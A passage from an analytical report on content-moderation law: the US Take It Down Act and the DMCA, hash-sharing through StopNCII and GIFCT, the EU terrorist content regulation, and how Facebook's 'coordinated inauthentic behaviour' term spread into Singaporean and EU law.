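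Congress turned this practice into a duty, which makes the Act a case of mandating. But the duty's legal form comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which since 1998 has let copyright owners send websites a signed notice asking them to take down infringing copies. Both laws call for a "physical or electronic signature" and for information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the material, and both protect a company that removes something in good faith even if the material turns out to be lawful.

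| | Copyright notice (DMCA, 1998) | Take It Down Act (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Signed, with location, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief | The same elements |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours |
| Copies | Only the material that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies" |
| Poster's reply | Counter-notice, after which the material normally goes back up unless the complainant sues | None |
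| Knowingly false request | Sender is liable for damages | No penalty |

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a company from liability for removing a user's post only if the company notifies the user and honours a counter-notice. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, offers similar protection but requires neither step.

### Where the 48 hours came from

Two earlier sources used the same 48-hour period. Pinterest told the California Attorney General in about 2015 that it aimed to take such images down within 48 hours and was often quicker. In Australia, Mitch Fifield's *Turnbull Government legislation to stop image based abuse passes the Senate* (2018) announced a bill allowing the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to order a platform or an individual to remove an image within 48 hours. Companies that did not comply could be fined up to 525,000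 Australian dollars.

The American sponsors are not known to have said that the limit came from either source, so borrowing is unproven. The Australian limit also starts when a regulator serves a notice, while the American limit starts when the platform receives the victim's request. The American platform therefore has to judge the claim, as well as find and remove the image, before time runs out. Australia has since shortened its limit to 24 hours, according to eSafety's *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse*.

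Some technology companies supported the bill that set the deadline. They were among more than 185 organisations represented in a letter urging the House to pass it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Momentum Builds for TAKE IT DOWN Act*. NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, led the letter.

### Hashes that the victim makes

A victim who gets one post removed may find the same picture on another site the next day. Facebook ran an early pilot to address this, in which people who feared a leak sent the picture to themselves on Facebook so the company could hash it. Critics objected that people had to hand over the image they wanted nobody to see.

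StopNCII, which the British charity South West Grid for Learning has run since 2021, removed that step. The person's own device computes the hash and sends only that, and participating platforms compare uploads with the list of hashes. Meta contributed engineering, money and policy support, and TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat and X have also joined. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which opened in 2023, before the Act of the same name, works the same way for images of people under 18.

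This design protects privacy but weakens the list, because nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures that victims hash. A trained analyst or moderator has normally looked at an image before it enters a child abuse database. With StopNCII, the platform that finds a match has to judge whether the image really is intimate and non-consensual. The service also cannot help someone who has no copy of the image, match a video once someone has edited it, or reach private or encrypted channels.

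The Act requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies", but it does not mention hashing. On a strict reading, a copy with one altered pixel is not identical. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable and advises companies to consider perceptual hashing, which also catches altered copies.

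### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The week before the deadline of 19 May 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to fifteen companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, TikTok and X. He told them that each violation could cost $53,088. He also advised them to accept requests from people without accounts, to give each request a tracking number, and to consider hashing what they remove and sharing the hashes with NCMEC for content showing minors and StopNCII for content showing adults.

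That last recommendation goes well beyond the text of the Act. A federal agency now recommends by name a registry that Meta helped to build, although companies that ignore the suggestion break no rule. Meta had already announced by April 2026, before the letters went out, that it would add hashes of the images it removes to StopNCII.

On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a site for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. The next day it sent warnings to twelve websites that offer nudify tools. Making an image is not an offence under the Act, so the agency relied on the Act's definition of a covered platform, which includes services that mainly host users' content and services that publish or host non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The FTC wrote that it had reason to believe each site was covered and had failed to provide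 a removal process, but it did not make a formal finding.

It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to general AI companies. Harlan and colleagues think the definition leaves their duties unclear, since a company that generates images does not obviously host what users upload. In March 2026, three women using the name Jane Doe filed a class action against xAI, arguing that its own systems had made and processed the images of them. Laws aimed at the tools themselves have developed separately.

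By mid-June, the enforcement steps Orrick listed were the two sets of letters, the complaints site and the arrests of two people in New York for violating the Act. In September, the FTC was still asking victims to come forward if a platform had not removed an image or replied within 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

### Reporting as victims find it

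Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, screen by screen, and found that the route differs on every service. Reddit lists non-consensual intimate media and the Take It Down Act as top-level choices. On Facebook and Instagram a victim has to look under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content", and on TikTok under "Violence or abuse" or "Sexual content". All seven services have at least one route that needs no account, but Reddit and Google steer people towards signing in. No platform gave a clear date for a decision or defined consent in its guidelines.

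While TikTok and X review a reported post, they hide it from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. The other platforms do not explain what happens to a post during review. Hiding the picture only from the victim is almost no help if her main worry is who else can see it.

The study is limited because the researchers imitated victims, did not measure how long removal takes, and did most of their work before the legal deadline. Crockett also advises StopNCII and CCRI. But earlier evidence from victims is consistent with the general finding. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, said in 2022 that more than half of people who had reported intimate image abuse to a platform got no reply, and that 41% had reported content more than three times to get one.

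Company figures are not enough to judge how well the system works. Only X and Reddit publish separate numbers for these images. Reddit received 137,536 reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The rest could include false reports, duplicates and real cases that moderators missed, but Reddit does not count these separately.

### Wrongful removal and the missing counter-notice

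The main objection to the Act is that it gives platforms an incentive to remove posts whether or not the request is valid. A company risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image up, but has legal protection if it wrongly removes a lawful post. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship", while accepting that NCII is a serious harm. CCRI, whose vice-president wrote the model statute, warned that the removal provision was "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguard against false complaints.

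The Act's text supports the worry, because the exceptions for matters of public concern and for images already shown in a public or commercial setting apply to the criminal offence but not to the removal duty. A user who posts a newsworthy picture of a politician may therefore commit no crime, yet the platform may have to delete the post if the politician sends a valid request. The Act also gives adult performers no right to respond to the report when a malicious stranger impersonates them and reports their clips.

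Mistakes about nudity are common even without this pressure. In the last quarter of 2025 users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 of the posts. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the share restored is a poor estimate of Meta's overall error rate, but it does show that appeals can correct many mistakes.

Harlan and colleagues reply that platforms should remove first and verify later. A wrongly deleted post can go back up after a few days, whereas an intimate image left up for those days may be copied many times and never fully disappear. This is a good argument for fast removal, but it depends on somebody checking afterwards, and they regret that the Act requires no appeals process. Defenders of the Act can also point out that the law requires a signed statement of good faith, and that Section 230 already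 protected platforms from most lawsuits over removal, but neither point helps a poster who wants the decision reviewed.

Copying the whole copyright procedure would be a poor fix, because a victim who received a counter-notice would have to go to court to keep the picture offline. An internal appeal, with the image hidden until the platform decides, would protect the poster and burden the victim much less. Platforms can already offer such appeals. Branum (2025) of CDT adds in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that abusive requests threaten the law's credibility as well as lawful speech, and urges companies to publish how they handle complaints.

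The criminal offence is easier to defend constitutionally. In 2018 Vermont's Supreme Court upheld a state law against disclosing explicit images without consent. A Texas appeals court struck down that state's law the same year, partly because the law applied regardless of the poster's intent, but the state's highest criminal court later reversed the decision. The federal exception for matters of public concern also follows First Amendment doctrine, which generally protects speech on public matters more than speech on private ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains.

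### The British rules

Britain has gone further than the United States on creating synthetic intimate images and on hashing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a synthetic intimate image of an adult without consent, while the American Take It Down Act punishes only publishing one or threatening to. In February 2026 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would require platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, the same limit as in the American Act.

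On 18 May 2026, the day before American enforcement began, Ofcom announced strengthened codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. The codes recommend that platforms use automated detection against intimate image abuse, and Ofcom, like the FTC, named StopNCII. The recommendation carries more weight in Britain because following the codes counts as complying with the law there.

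## Terrorist content: a shared industry database and the EU's one-hour rule

Terrorist propaganda is harder to catalogue than abuse images because the same clip can be a recruitment tool in one post and news in another, and because governments disagree about what terrorism is. Even so, four companies agreed in 2016 to share hashes of terrorist images, and in 2021 the EU adopted a law that gives platforms one hour to obey an official order to remove terrorist content. Little of the law's wording came from the companies, but the threat of such a law probably helped prompt them to create the database.

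### Why the companies built a database

In 2008 the US senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube take down hundreds of al-Qaeda videos. YouTube removed eighty and left many others up. In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, Citron (2018) asks why the same industry gave way to European governments less than a decade later.

European police already had a way to get material removed without going to court. In a referral, a police unit points a platform to a post and asks it to check the post against its own rules. A British unit got 249,091 items removed this way between 2010 and 2015. Europol, the EU's police agency, opened its own unit in 2015, and platforms removed 91% of what it reported. After that year's terrorist attacks, European politicians wanted faster removal and threatened companies with criminal and civil penalties. In December 2015 the European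 Commission set up the EU Internet Forum, where officials met Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube.

One suggestion was to do for terrorist images what PhotoDNA had done for child abuse images. The companies at first declined. Executives said that nobody agreed on what counted as terrorist speech, and they worried that governments would use a shared list to silence critics. About six months later, on 5 December 2016, the same four companies announced the database. The Commission was about to publish a critical review of how they handled hate speech under a separate voluntary code. The review found that they had assessed only 40% of reports within 24 hours and removed 28% of the reported posts. Citron thinks the companies timed their announcement to reduce the impact of this criticism.

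*Negotiating Responses to Online Terrorism Threats in the EU* (Borelli, 2025), which draws on 31 interviews and 273 company documents, also describes companies regulating themselves to head off costly legislation. But Borelli found that officials and companies were both enthusiastic about automated moderation. Microsoft, for example, was already funding Farid's work on hashing terrorist material when the other firms were still wary. Government pressure therefore explains when the companies agreed better than why they chose this method.

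### What may go into the database

The companies promised to share hashes only of the most extreme material, which was likely to break every company's policies. Each company reviews matching posts under its own rules, so a match does not automatically lead to deletion. The database now belongs to GIFCT, which the four companies launched in 2017 and which became an independent organisation in 2020. According to GIFCT, a member that adds a hash also attaches labels describing the content and any terrorist group behind it, and other members can record whether they agree.

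At first, a file qualified for the database only if a member company had removed it from its own service as terrorist content and a group on the UN Security Council's sanctions list had produced it. GIFCT (2021), in a review of its criteria, explained that the founders needed common ground because there was no internationally agreed definition of terrorism. The industry therefore took its core test from a public body. The database then sorted these files by four kinds of behaviour. In July 2021 it held about 320,000 distinct images and videos, divided as follows.

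| Label | What it covers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glorification of terrorist acts | Material from a listed group that praises or condones an attack after the fact | 77.2% |
| Graphic violence against defenceless people | Murder, torture or rape of prisoners and other non-combatants, from a listed group | 14.3% |
| Recruitment and instruction | Attempts by a listed group to win or direct followers | 1.7% |
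| Imminent credible threat | A listed group's specific public threat against civilians | 0.1% |
| Attackers' own footage | Recordings from three attacks, in Christchurch, Halle and Glendale | 6.7% |

The UN list brought its own gaps with it. Nearly all the hashes concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other groups that the UN had designated. On 15 March 2019 a far-right gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting on Facebook. Because he had no link to a listed group, the existing rules did not cover his video. GIFCT made an exception for it and in April 2019 turned the exception into a procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. It applies when four conditions are all met:

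- There has been a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event.
- Someone has recorded or livestreamed it.
- The recording shows murder or attempted murder.
- It is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely online that it seems certain to reach them.

GIFCT used the protocol twice in the next two years, after attacks in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 and Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020.

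The database still excluded these attackers' written manifestos, partly because it accepted only images and video, while manifestos usually circulate as PDF files. The 2021 review emphasized this gap. The man who killed 23 people in El Paso in 2019 had cited the Christchurch manifesto as an inspiration, yet members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the text. After the review, GIFCT added attackers' manifestos and web addresses that lead to material the criteria already cover. A later working group, described in GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, proposed changes to make the database more accurate and transparent, which GIFCT planned to introduce during 2025.

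### The EU's definition and the one-hour order

The Commission proposed its regulation on 12 September 2018. Talks between Parliament and the Council started in autumn 2019, continued through the pandemic, and ended in December 2020, after new terrorist attacks in Europe that autumn. According to *Addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (Luyten, 2021), the main disputes concerned cross-border orders and the use of automated filters. The rules have applied since 7 June 2022.

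The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) defines terrorist content as material that does at least one of five things:

- incites people to commit terrorist offences, including by glorifying terrorist acts, and so creates a danger that someone will commit one;
- solicits someone to commit or contribute to such an offence;
- solicits someone to take part in a terrorist group's activities;
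- gives instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of committing such an offence;
- threatens to commit one.

All five refer back to offences in the EU's Terrorism Directive of 2017, a criminal law measure, so the definition does not appear to draw on company rules. The regulation also differs from GIFCT in how it treats the producer. Production by a group on the EU's own sanctions list is an important factor in the assessment but does not settle it. News reporting, education, art and research fall outside the definition. A lone attacker's call to violence can therefore be terrorist content under EU law even though GIFCT's original criteria excluded it, and a listed group's video inside a news report may be lawful even though its hash is in the database.

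Borrowing from criminal law also has drawbacks. Albus's *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* cites the legal scholar Martin Scheinin, who objects that the Directive's offences depend on a person's aim or knowledge. A criminal court can establish these from evidence, but an official looking at a video often cannot. The Commission's draft had covered "promoting the activities of a terrorist group", but the Regulation's final text narrowed this to material that solicits participation.

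A removal order works like this:

1. An authority in any member state fills in a standard form that gives the web address, the reasons and the part of the definition that applies. Each state chooses its authority, which may be the police, and no judge need approve the order first.
2. If the authority has never sent that company an order, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency.
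3. The company removes the content, or blocks it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order.
4. If the company is based in another member state, the authority there receives a copy. It can cancel the order within 72 hours if the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. The company or the user can also ask for this check.

The company can challenge an order in court, but it must remove the content in the meantime. Systematic or persistent failure to comply can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

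Critics quoted by Albus argue that one hour leaves the company no time for serious legal analysis. The justification for the deadline is that the authority has already done the analysis and that terrorist material spreads fast. This depends on the authority being reliable, so the lack of a judge at the first stage matters more than the length of the deadline.

The one-hour limit came from public authorities, not the companies. Germany's 2017 law on social networks gave companies 24 hours to act on manifestly unlawful posts. In March 2018 the Commission recommended that companies deal with police referrals about terrorist content within an hour as a general rule. Six months later, its draft law applied the same limit to binding orders.

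### "Specific measures"

The regulation also covers companies' own moderation. A company must take "specific measures" once an authority in its home country decides, on objective grounds, that it is "exposed to terrorist content". The regulation's example of such grounds is two or more final removal orders in the past 12 months. An order becomes final only once the time for appeal has passed or an appeal has failed. Summaries often simplify this to say that two removal orders within 12 months trigger the duty.

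If an exposed company has terms of service, they must ban terrorist content, and the company must enforce the ban. It must also act against such content, for instance by hiring staff, improving its technology or making it easier for users to report posts. It must report on these measures within three months and then every year. The authority can require it to do more but cannot dictate how.

The draft would have required more of companies. They would have had to report on the proactive measures they took, "including by using automated tools", to detect terrorist content and keep removed items from returning, and an authority could have imposed particular measures on a company that resisted. *The European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Robinson, 2018) linked this part of the draft to the industry's shared hash database. The connection is plausible, since hashing detects repeat uploads.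 The final regulation does not require companies to use automated tools, and it imposes no general duty to monitor users. Companies may still use such tools, and Albus expects many to do so, because filters are an obvious way to satisfy the authority.

This is a partial case of mandating because the EU requires some companies to do what the large platforms already did. It uses a definition from criminal law and does not require the shared database.

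### How the referral clause fell out

Article 5 of the 2018 draft would have given company rules a much larger role by putting referrals into law. A national authority or Europol could send a company a post, and the company had to assess it "as a matter of priority" against its own terms and conditions. The draft called this "voluntary consideration", but Robinson pointed out that the assessment was compulsory, because a company could face penalties for handling referrals badly. The company could still leave the post up. If it took the post down, the user could challenge the removal only through the company's own complaints procedure.

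In a 2019 piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Daphne Keller explained how this could change platforms' own rules. Police would prefer referrals to orders because a referral needs little legal analysis. A company that refused a referral would risk an order on the same post, and under the drafts then in circulation, one or several orders would oblige it to build filters and report to a regulator every year, which could ruin a small company. It would be cheaper to accept every referral and, where the terms did not already forbid the post, to interpret them more broadly. Because platforms apply their terms worldwide, the strictest police force in the EU could end up deciding what people in other countries can read.

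The argument is strongest for small companies. Facebook and YouTube already had filters and could afford to go to court, so an order would have cost them less. Keller also concluded that those two companies would choose which questions of speech law reached a judge.

The final regulation omits the referral clause, probably because Parliament removed it. Keller noted that two of Parliament's committees had proposed sensible amendments, while the Council's changes were largely cosmetic. When Parliament adopted its own version in April 2019, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the result in the title of *EU Parliament deletes the worst threats to freedom of expression* (2019). The Council's negotiating position still provided for referrals in September 2020.

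The regulation's preamble calls referrals an effective and swift tool and keeps them available alongside removal orders, with the final decision left to the company. The final regulation dropped the legal duty to assess referrals and the penalty that enforced it. That clause would have been an unusually strong form of pointing, because police would have invoked a company's private rules and the state would have punished a company that was slow to consult them.

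### What the transparency reports count

Companies and authorities must publish yearly figures. Albus examined the early reports from Facebook and Google, and the numbers for 2023, the first full year, are lopsided:

| | Facebook | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests received as removal orders | 143 | 0 |
| Valid orders from a competent authority | 15 | 0 |
| Orders that led to removal or blocking | 10 | 0 |
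| Items removed under the company's own policies | 6.1 million | over 16.3 million |

In the last row, Facebook's total covers three policies, on dangerous organisations, on violence and incitement, and on coordinating harm and promoting crime. Facebook called them "congruent" with the EU's definition, but the second and third cover much more than terrorism. Google did not say how many of its items met the legal definition. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether the companies were enforcing the law efficiently or removing a lot of lawful speech. Albus's main complaint is that member states have handed the work to companies without learning how they do it.

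Later figures are larger but still small compared with the companies' own removals. Germany's federal police issued 245 removal orders in 2025, down from 482 in 2024, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). The German regulator attributes the fall to referrals, which now lead platforms to take down more of the content before an order is needed. Providers failed to carry out only 0.8% of the orders, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026), and 203 of the 245 went to companies outside Germany. In Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, the police issued one order in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

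So at least in Germany, much of the removal happens through referrals, the informal tool that lawmakers left out of the regulation's binding rules. Keller's prediction was partly right, because companies do accept referrals when an order could follow. Nobody has published how many of the referred posts were lawful or whether companies stretched their terms to remove them, so the rest of the prediction remains untested.

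A report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights on the Terrorist Content Online Regulation discusses the practical obstacles users face in seeking a remedy and how little incentive they have to try. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026), the Commission announced in February 2026 that it would complete its own evaluation of the regulation. It can propose amendments as a result.

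### Censorship creep

Citron calls the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals "censorship creep". She contrasts the 2016 database with the bans on intimate images, which companies adopted after years of lobbying by campaigners and some embarrassing publicity. The campaigners could drive away some of a company's users and advertisers, but a European government could make hosting users' posts prohibitively expensive. She thinks it is misleading to call what companies did under that threat voluntary. Citron knows the campaigners' side well as an adviser to CCRI, and she has also advised Facebook and Twitter without pay.

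She then gives three reasons why rules made this way tend to spread. First, the terms are vague. In 2016 the four companies defined terrorist content differently, and a government unhappy with other material could ask them to stretch the definition. Second, enforcement is global. A court can usually order a platform to block a post only in the court's own country, but a company that removes a post under its terms of service usually removes it everywhere. Third, the process is opaque. The 2016 announcement did not make clear whether people could contest the inclusion of their content in the database.

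Supporters of the database replied that the equivalent list for child abuse images had never expanded to cover other subjects. Citron accepted this but thought the comparison failed. Child abuse images are illegal by their nature, and NCMEC has long experience of recognising them, but whether a violent video is terrorist propaganda depends on the message around it. She feared that governments would press companies to add all kinds of graphic violence to the database, or even videos of political protests.

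### Did the database creep?

The database's criteria now also cover far-right attackers, texts and web addresses. Borelli describes a similar widening across the field after Christchurch, from the Islamic State to "terrorist and violent extremist content", a phrase she thinks conveniently avoids the argument over what terrorism is. In 2019 New Zealand and France also launched the Christchurch Call, which brought governments and companies from outside the EU into the same effort.

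The causes fit Citron's account less well. She describes a government pressing companies to add what it dislikes. A government did play a part in 2019, since GIFCT cited New Zealand's decision that the video and the manifesto were illegal as one reason for acting. But the video was also spreading rapidly across platforms, and it would have been odd to leave it out of the database because its maker belonged to no listed group. In 2021 the pressure came largely from critics who wanted a broader list on human rights grounds. GIFCT had commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which reported a widespread view that the narrow criteria reflected bias in counter-terrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacists.

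The additions have also stayed close to the original purpose. Each covers either material from people who carried out attacks or links to material that already qualifies. The published criteria do not cover protests, pornography or violence in general. On this evidence, the database has crept modestly, as a narrow rule widened in steps, but the published criteria do not bear out Citron's worst fear, that it would become a tool for suppressing dissent.

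Her point about vague terms holds up better. In July 2021 more than three-quarters of the entries were labelled glorification, which leaves the most to a reviewer's judgement because it includes anything that "condones" an attack. The condition about who produced the file limits the problem, because an ordinary user's approving comment does not qualify. But it does not help a journalist or archivist who uploads a listed group's video to document a crime, because their copy has the same hash as the propagandist's. How that copy is treated then depends on whether the company that receives the match looks at the context.

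An order under the EU regulation applies only in the EU. X withholds the content there and leaves it visible elsewhere, and its *TERREG Report 2025* counts 3 accounts and 12 posts affected by orders that year. By contrast, a company that acts on a database match under its own terms will usually remove the post worldwide, even in countries where it is legal.

GIFCT has not answered Citron directly, but its published case for expansion serves as a reply. It says the wider criteria are meant to address a wider range of terrorist activity and correct the field's disproportionate focus on Islamist terrorism, while taking account of the human rights of vulnerable people. It also stresses that members have different policies and that it does not tell them how to use the hashes or enforce their rules. The first argument is good, because a list that blocked an Islamic State execution video but ignored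 the Christchurch video would be hard to defend. The second is weaker, because a platform with few reviewers may simply remove whatever matches and so rely on another company's judgement.

Citron had asked for clear definitions, detailed transparency and an ombudsman to oversee the database. GIFCT now publishes its criteria and has published the share of entries under each label, which partly meets the first two requests. But the published figures do not show whether any particular entry belongs in the database. Outsiders cannot check the entries themselves because nobody can turn a hash back into the original picture, which is also why companies can share hashes safely.

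## Coordinated inauthentic behaviour and trusted flaggers: terms that companies coined

Two terms in platform regulation appear to have started inside companies, unlike the industry's categories for abuse images and terrorist propaganda, which rest on definitions from criminal law or the UN. Facebook introduced "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018 for networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them. "Trusted flagger" was YouTube's name for people and organisations whose reports its moderators review first. Singapore put Facebook's phrase into a statute. The EU left that phrase out of the Digital Services Act (DSA), but the act has an article on trusted flaggers.

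### How Facebook arrived at the phrase

Facebook's security staff had long dealt with hacked accounts, malware, spam and scams. After the 2016 US presidential election they also needed a term for covert political campaigns. "Fake news" was unsuitable because people applied it to everything from hoaxes to parody. Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017), in *Information Operations and Facebook*, proposed "false amplifiers", which they defined as "coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts with the intent of manipulating political discussion". This definition already contains two of the three words in the later label "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". The paper also contains the principle that Facebook should judge how accounts behave and ignore what they publish.

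Facebook took another year to settle on the label. After Mark Zuckerberg appeared before Congress in April 2018, a company statement printed by Marketplace (2018) still referred to "coordinated inauthentic activities". On 31 July, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts for breaking "our ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior". This is the earliest announcement on a list that Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, published in December to explain the term. Facebook's *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Elections* (2020) dates the first removals under the policy to September 2017, but the company may have applied the name to them later. Outsiders also treated the phrase as Facebook's own, as in the draft glossary by Belli and colleagues, which calls it a concept that Facebook uses.

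The network that Facebook removed in July 2018 had spent roughly $11,000 on about 150 advertisements, and more than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of its Pages. One Page, "Resisters", had created an event for a protest in Washington and persuaded the administrators of five genuine Pages to co-host it. Facebook found links to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind earlier fake accounts, but declined to say who ran the network. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer, wrote that the company could enforce its rules without knowing who was responsible.

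### A definition that kept moving

In September 2018 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2018) that "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" meant multiple accounts, whether fake or authentic, working together to mislead people.

A year later, *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) announced graded penalties. Facebook would remove the whole network behind a domestic, non-government campaign if fake accounts were central to the operation. The broadest penalties, including removal of the people and organisations responsible, would apply to foreign-led campaigns and to campaigns by a government against its own citizens. Deception that did not rely mainly on fake accounts became plain "inauthentic behaviour" and might bring only a warning.

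Meta has since rewritten the policy several times, according to the change log in its *Inauthentic Behavior*. At one stage, to fall under the policy, a network had to use adversarial methods, pursue strategic objectives through a variety of techniques, and primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Of these conditions, the current text keeps only the use of adversarial methods, meaning methods for evading detection or appearing authentic. It still requires false identities to be central. Meta has also dropped the separate ban on government interference, though a government's covert campaign against its own citizens can still break the general rule.

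### Singapore copied the phrase

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) uses Facebook's exact phrase, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". The government introduced the bill in April 2019, eight months after Facebook's July announcement, and the Act came into force on 2 October. It defines the phrase as coordinated activity through two or more online accounts to mislead users in Singapore "as to any matter". The definition excludes a single person's accounts if none of them is fake or run by a bot.

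Singapore's definition is close to Sandberg's from 2018 and wider than the one Gleicher published in the month the Act took effect. Three friends who agree to post the same lie about a restaurant from their own accounts would meet the Singaporean definition but not Meta's current one, which requires false identities. The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is so unusual, and the dates are so close, that Singapore is very unlikely to have coined it independently.

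The Act's sanction applies to fewer cases than its definition covers. According to the Singapore government, an Account Restriction Direction applies to inauthentic accounts or bots that have spread a falsehood or taken part in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so the three friends would keep their accounts. The direction must also be in the public interest, which under the Act includes preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government. Facebook had presented its rule as politically neutral, but in Singapore the authority that applies the rule takes instructions from a minister and may consider public confidence in the government.

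### What the EU kept and what it reworded

The EU's early papers on disinformation used plainer words. The Commission's April 2018 communication dealt with fake accounts and bots, and in the Code of Practice on Disinformation that September, platforms promised clear policies on identity and the misuse of automated bots. The strengthened code of 2022 uses Facebook's phrase. The signatories' list of manipulative practices includes using accounts that participate in "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", as well as impersonation and buying fake engagement.

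The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) uses the words "coordinated" and "inauthentic" but not the full phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections or public health. They must consider how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation" affects those risks. Recital 84, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such manipulation as "oftentimes, coordinated" and gives fake accounts, bots and deceptive use as examples. Recital 104 mentions "coordinated operations" that amplify information.

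Lawmakers also changed manipulation from a separate category of systemic risk in the Commission's 2020 draft to a factor that can worsen any of the risks listed in the final Act. A platform therefore need not treat every fake-account network as a systemic risk, but it must assess how such networks affect elections, health and the other listed areas.

The Act does not define "inauthentic". The recital's examples help with obvious cases, such as a thousand invented profiles, but not with a campaign of real supporters who hide that a party office writes their posts. Each platform therefore has to decide for itself what counts as inauthentic, and its own policy is the most convenient source for a definition.

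Facebook's full phrase has nonetheless acquired some legal weight. When the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, it listed the company's handling of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" among its suspicions. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the 2022 code as a code of conduct under the DSA. For large platforms that sign it, the yearly independent audit now covers their commitments under the code. The Act thus points to the company's term indirectly, through a code that uses it.

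### Who decides which campaigns count

*Hoodwinked* (2020), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, called the policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour "still somewhat cloaked in mystery" after two years of published takedowns. Critics object that a private company decides which political campaigns are deceptive, and that its standard is loose enough to include ordinary organising.

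Facebook's employees had raised the same problem. *Content Standards Forum* (2018), the minutes of an internal Facebook meeting that November, records that the company had removed a Page and a group belonging to Alternative for Sweden, a political party. Facebook's investigators had found the party covertly coordinating shares to make its posts look more popular than they were. One participant asked how this differed from a party holding a private conference call with its social media managers. The reply was that the activity "wasn't necessarily a secret" and that a warning or a limit on features might have been the better response. The participants also discussed Indian journalists whose accounts a spam filter had disabled because they kept re-sharing their own articles. The staff proposing a wider rule warned that enforcement based on behaviour is prone to false positives and could remove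 genuine political speech, but the meeting adopted the rule.

Two years later, Facebook conceded in its *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) that some cases had no agreed answer. Its examples were a local candidate who sets up Pages without disclosing who runs them, and an agency that writes posts to look like the work of ordinary people. The company asked for "a broader societal discussion" about where the limits should be.

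Gleicher replied to the critics that Facebook acts on behaviour, regardless of who the people are or what they say. Most posts in these campaigns are not provably false and would be acceptable if genuine users shared them. Facebook (2018) had made a similar point in October, when it removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts whose posts were often indistinguishable from legitimate debate. If moderators had judged the posts instead of the behaviour, they would have had to choose between political opinions or leave the networks alone.

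The argument is convincing as a defence of the rule's wording, because left-wing and right-wing networks of fake accounts break the rule in the same way. It is less convincing as an account of the whole system. Since 2019 the penalty has depended partly on who runs a campaign, with foreign and government operations treated more harshly. Someone also has to choose which networks to investigate and how much coordination is too much, and bias could affect those choices without appearing in the policy. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), the company had reported more than 150 such campaigns in over 50 countries by May 2021, but Meta states that its reports do not cover every enforcement. Outsiders can therefore check the cases Meta publishes, but not those it overlooked or chose not to pursue.

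### YouTube's trusted flaggers

YouTube's programme is older, dating from October 2012 according to Schroeder's *Just how trustworthy is YouTube’s ‘Trusted Flagger’ program?*. Tubefilter's *Shifting Focus Within YouTube’s ‘Trusted Flagger’ Program Has Angered Some Participants* (2021) also gives 2012. YouTube invited volunteers who had reported many videos with high accuracy, as well as charities and government agencies. Members could report videos in bulk, see what YouTube decided and get a faster review.

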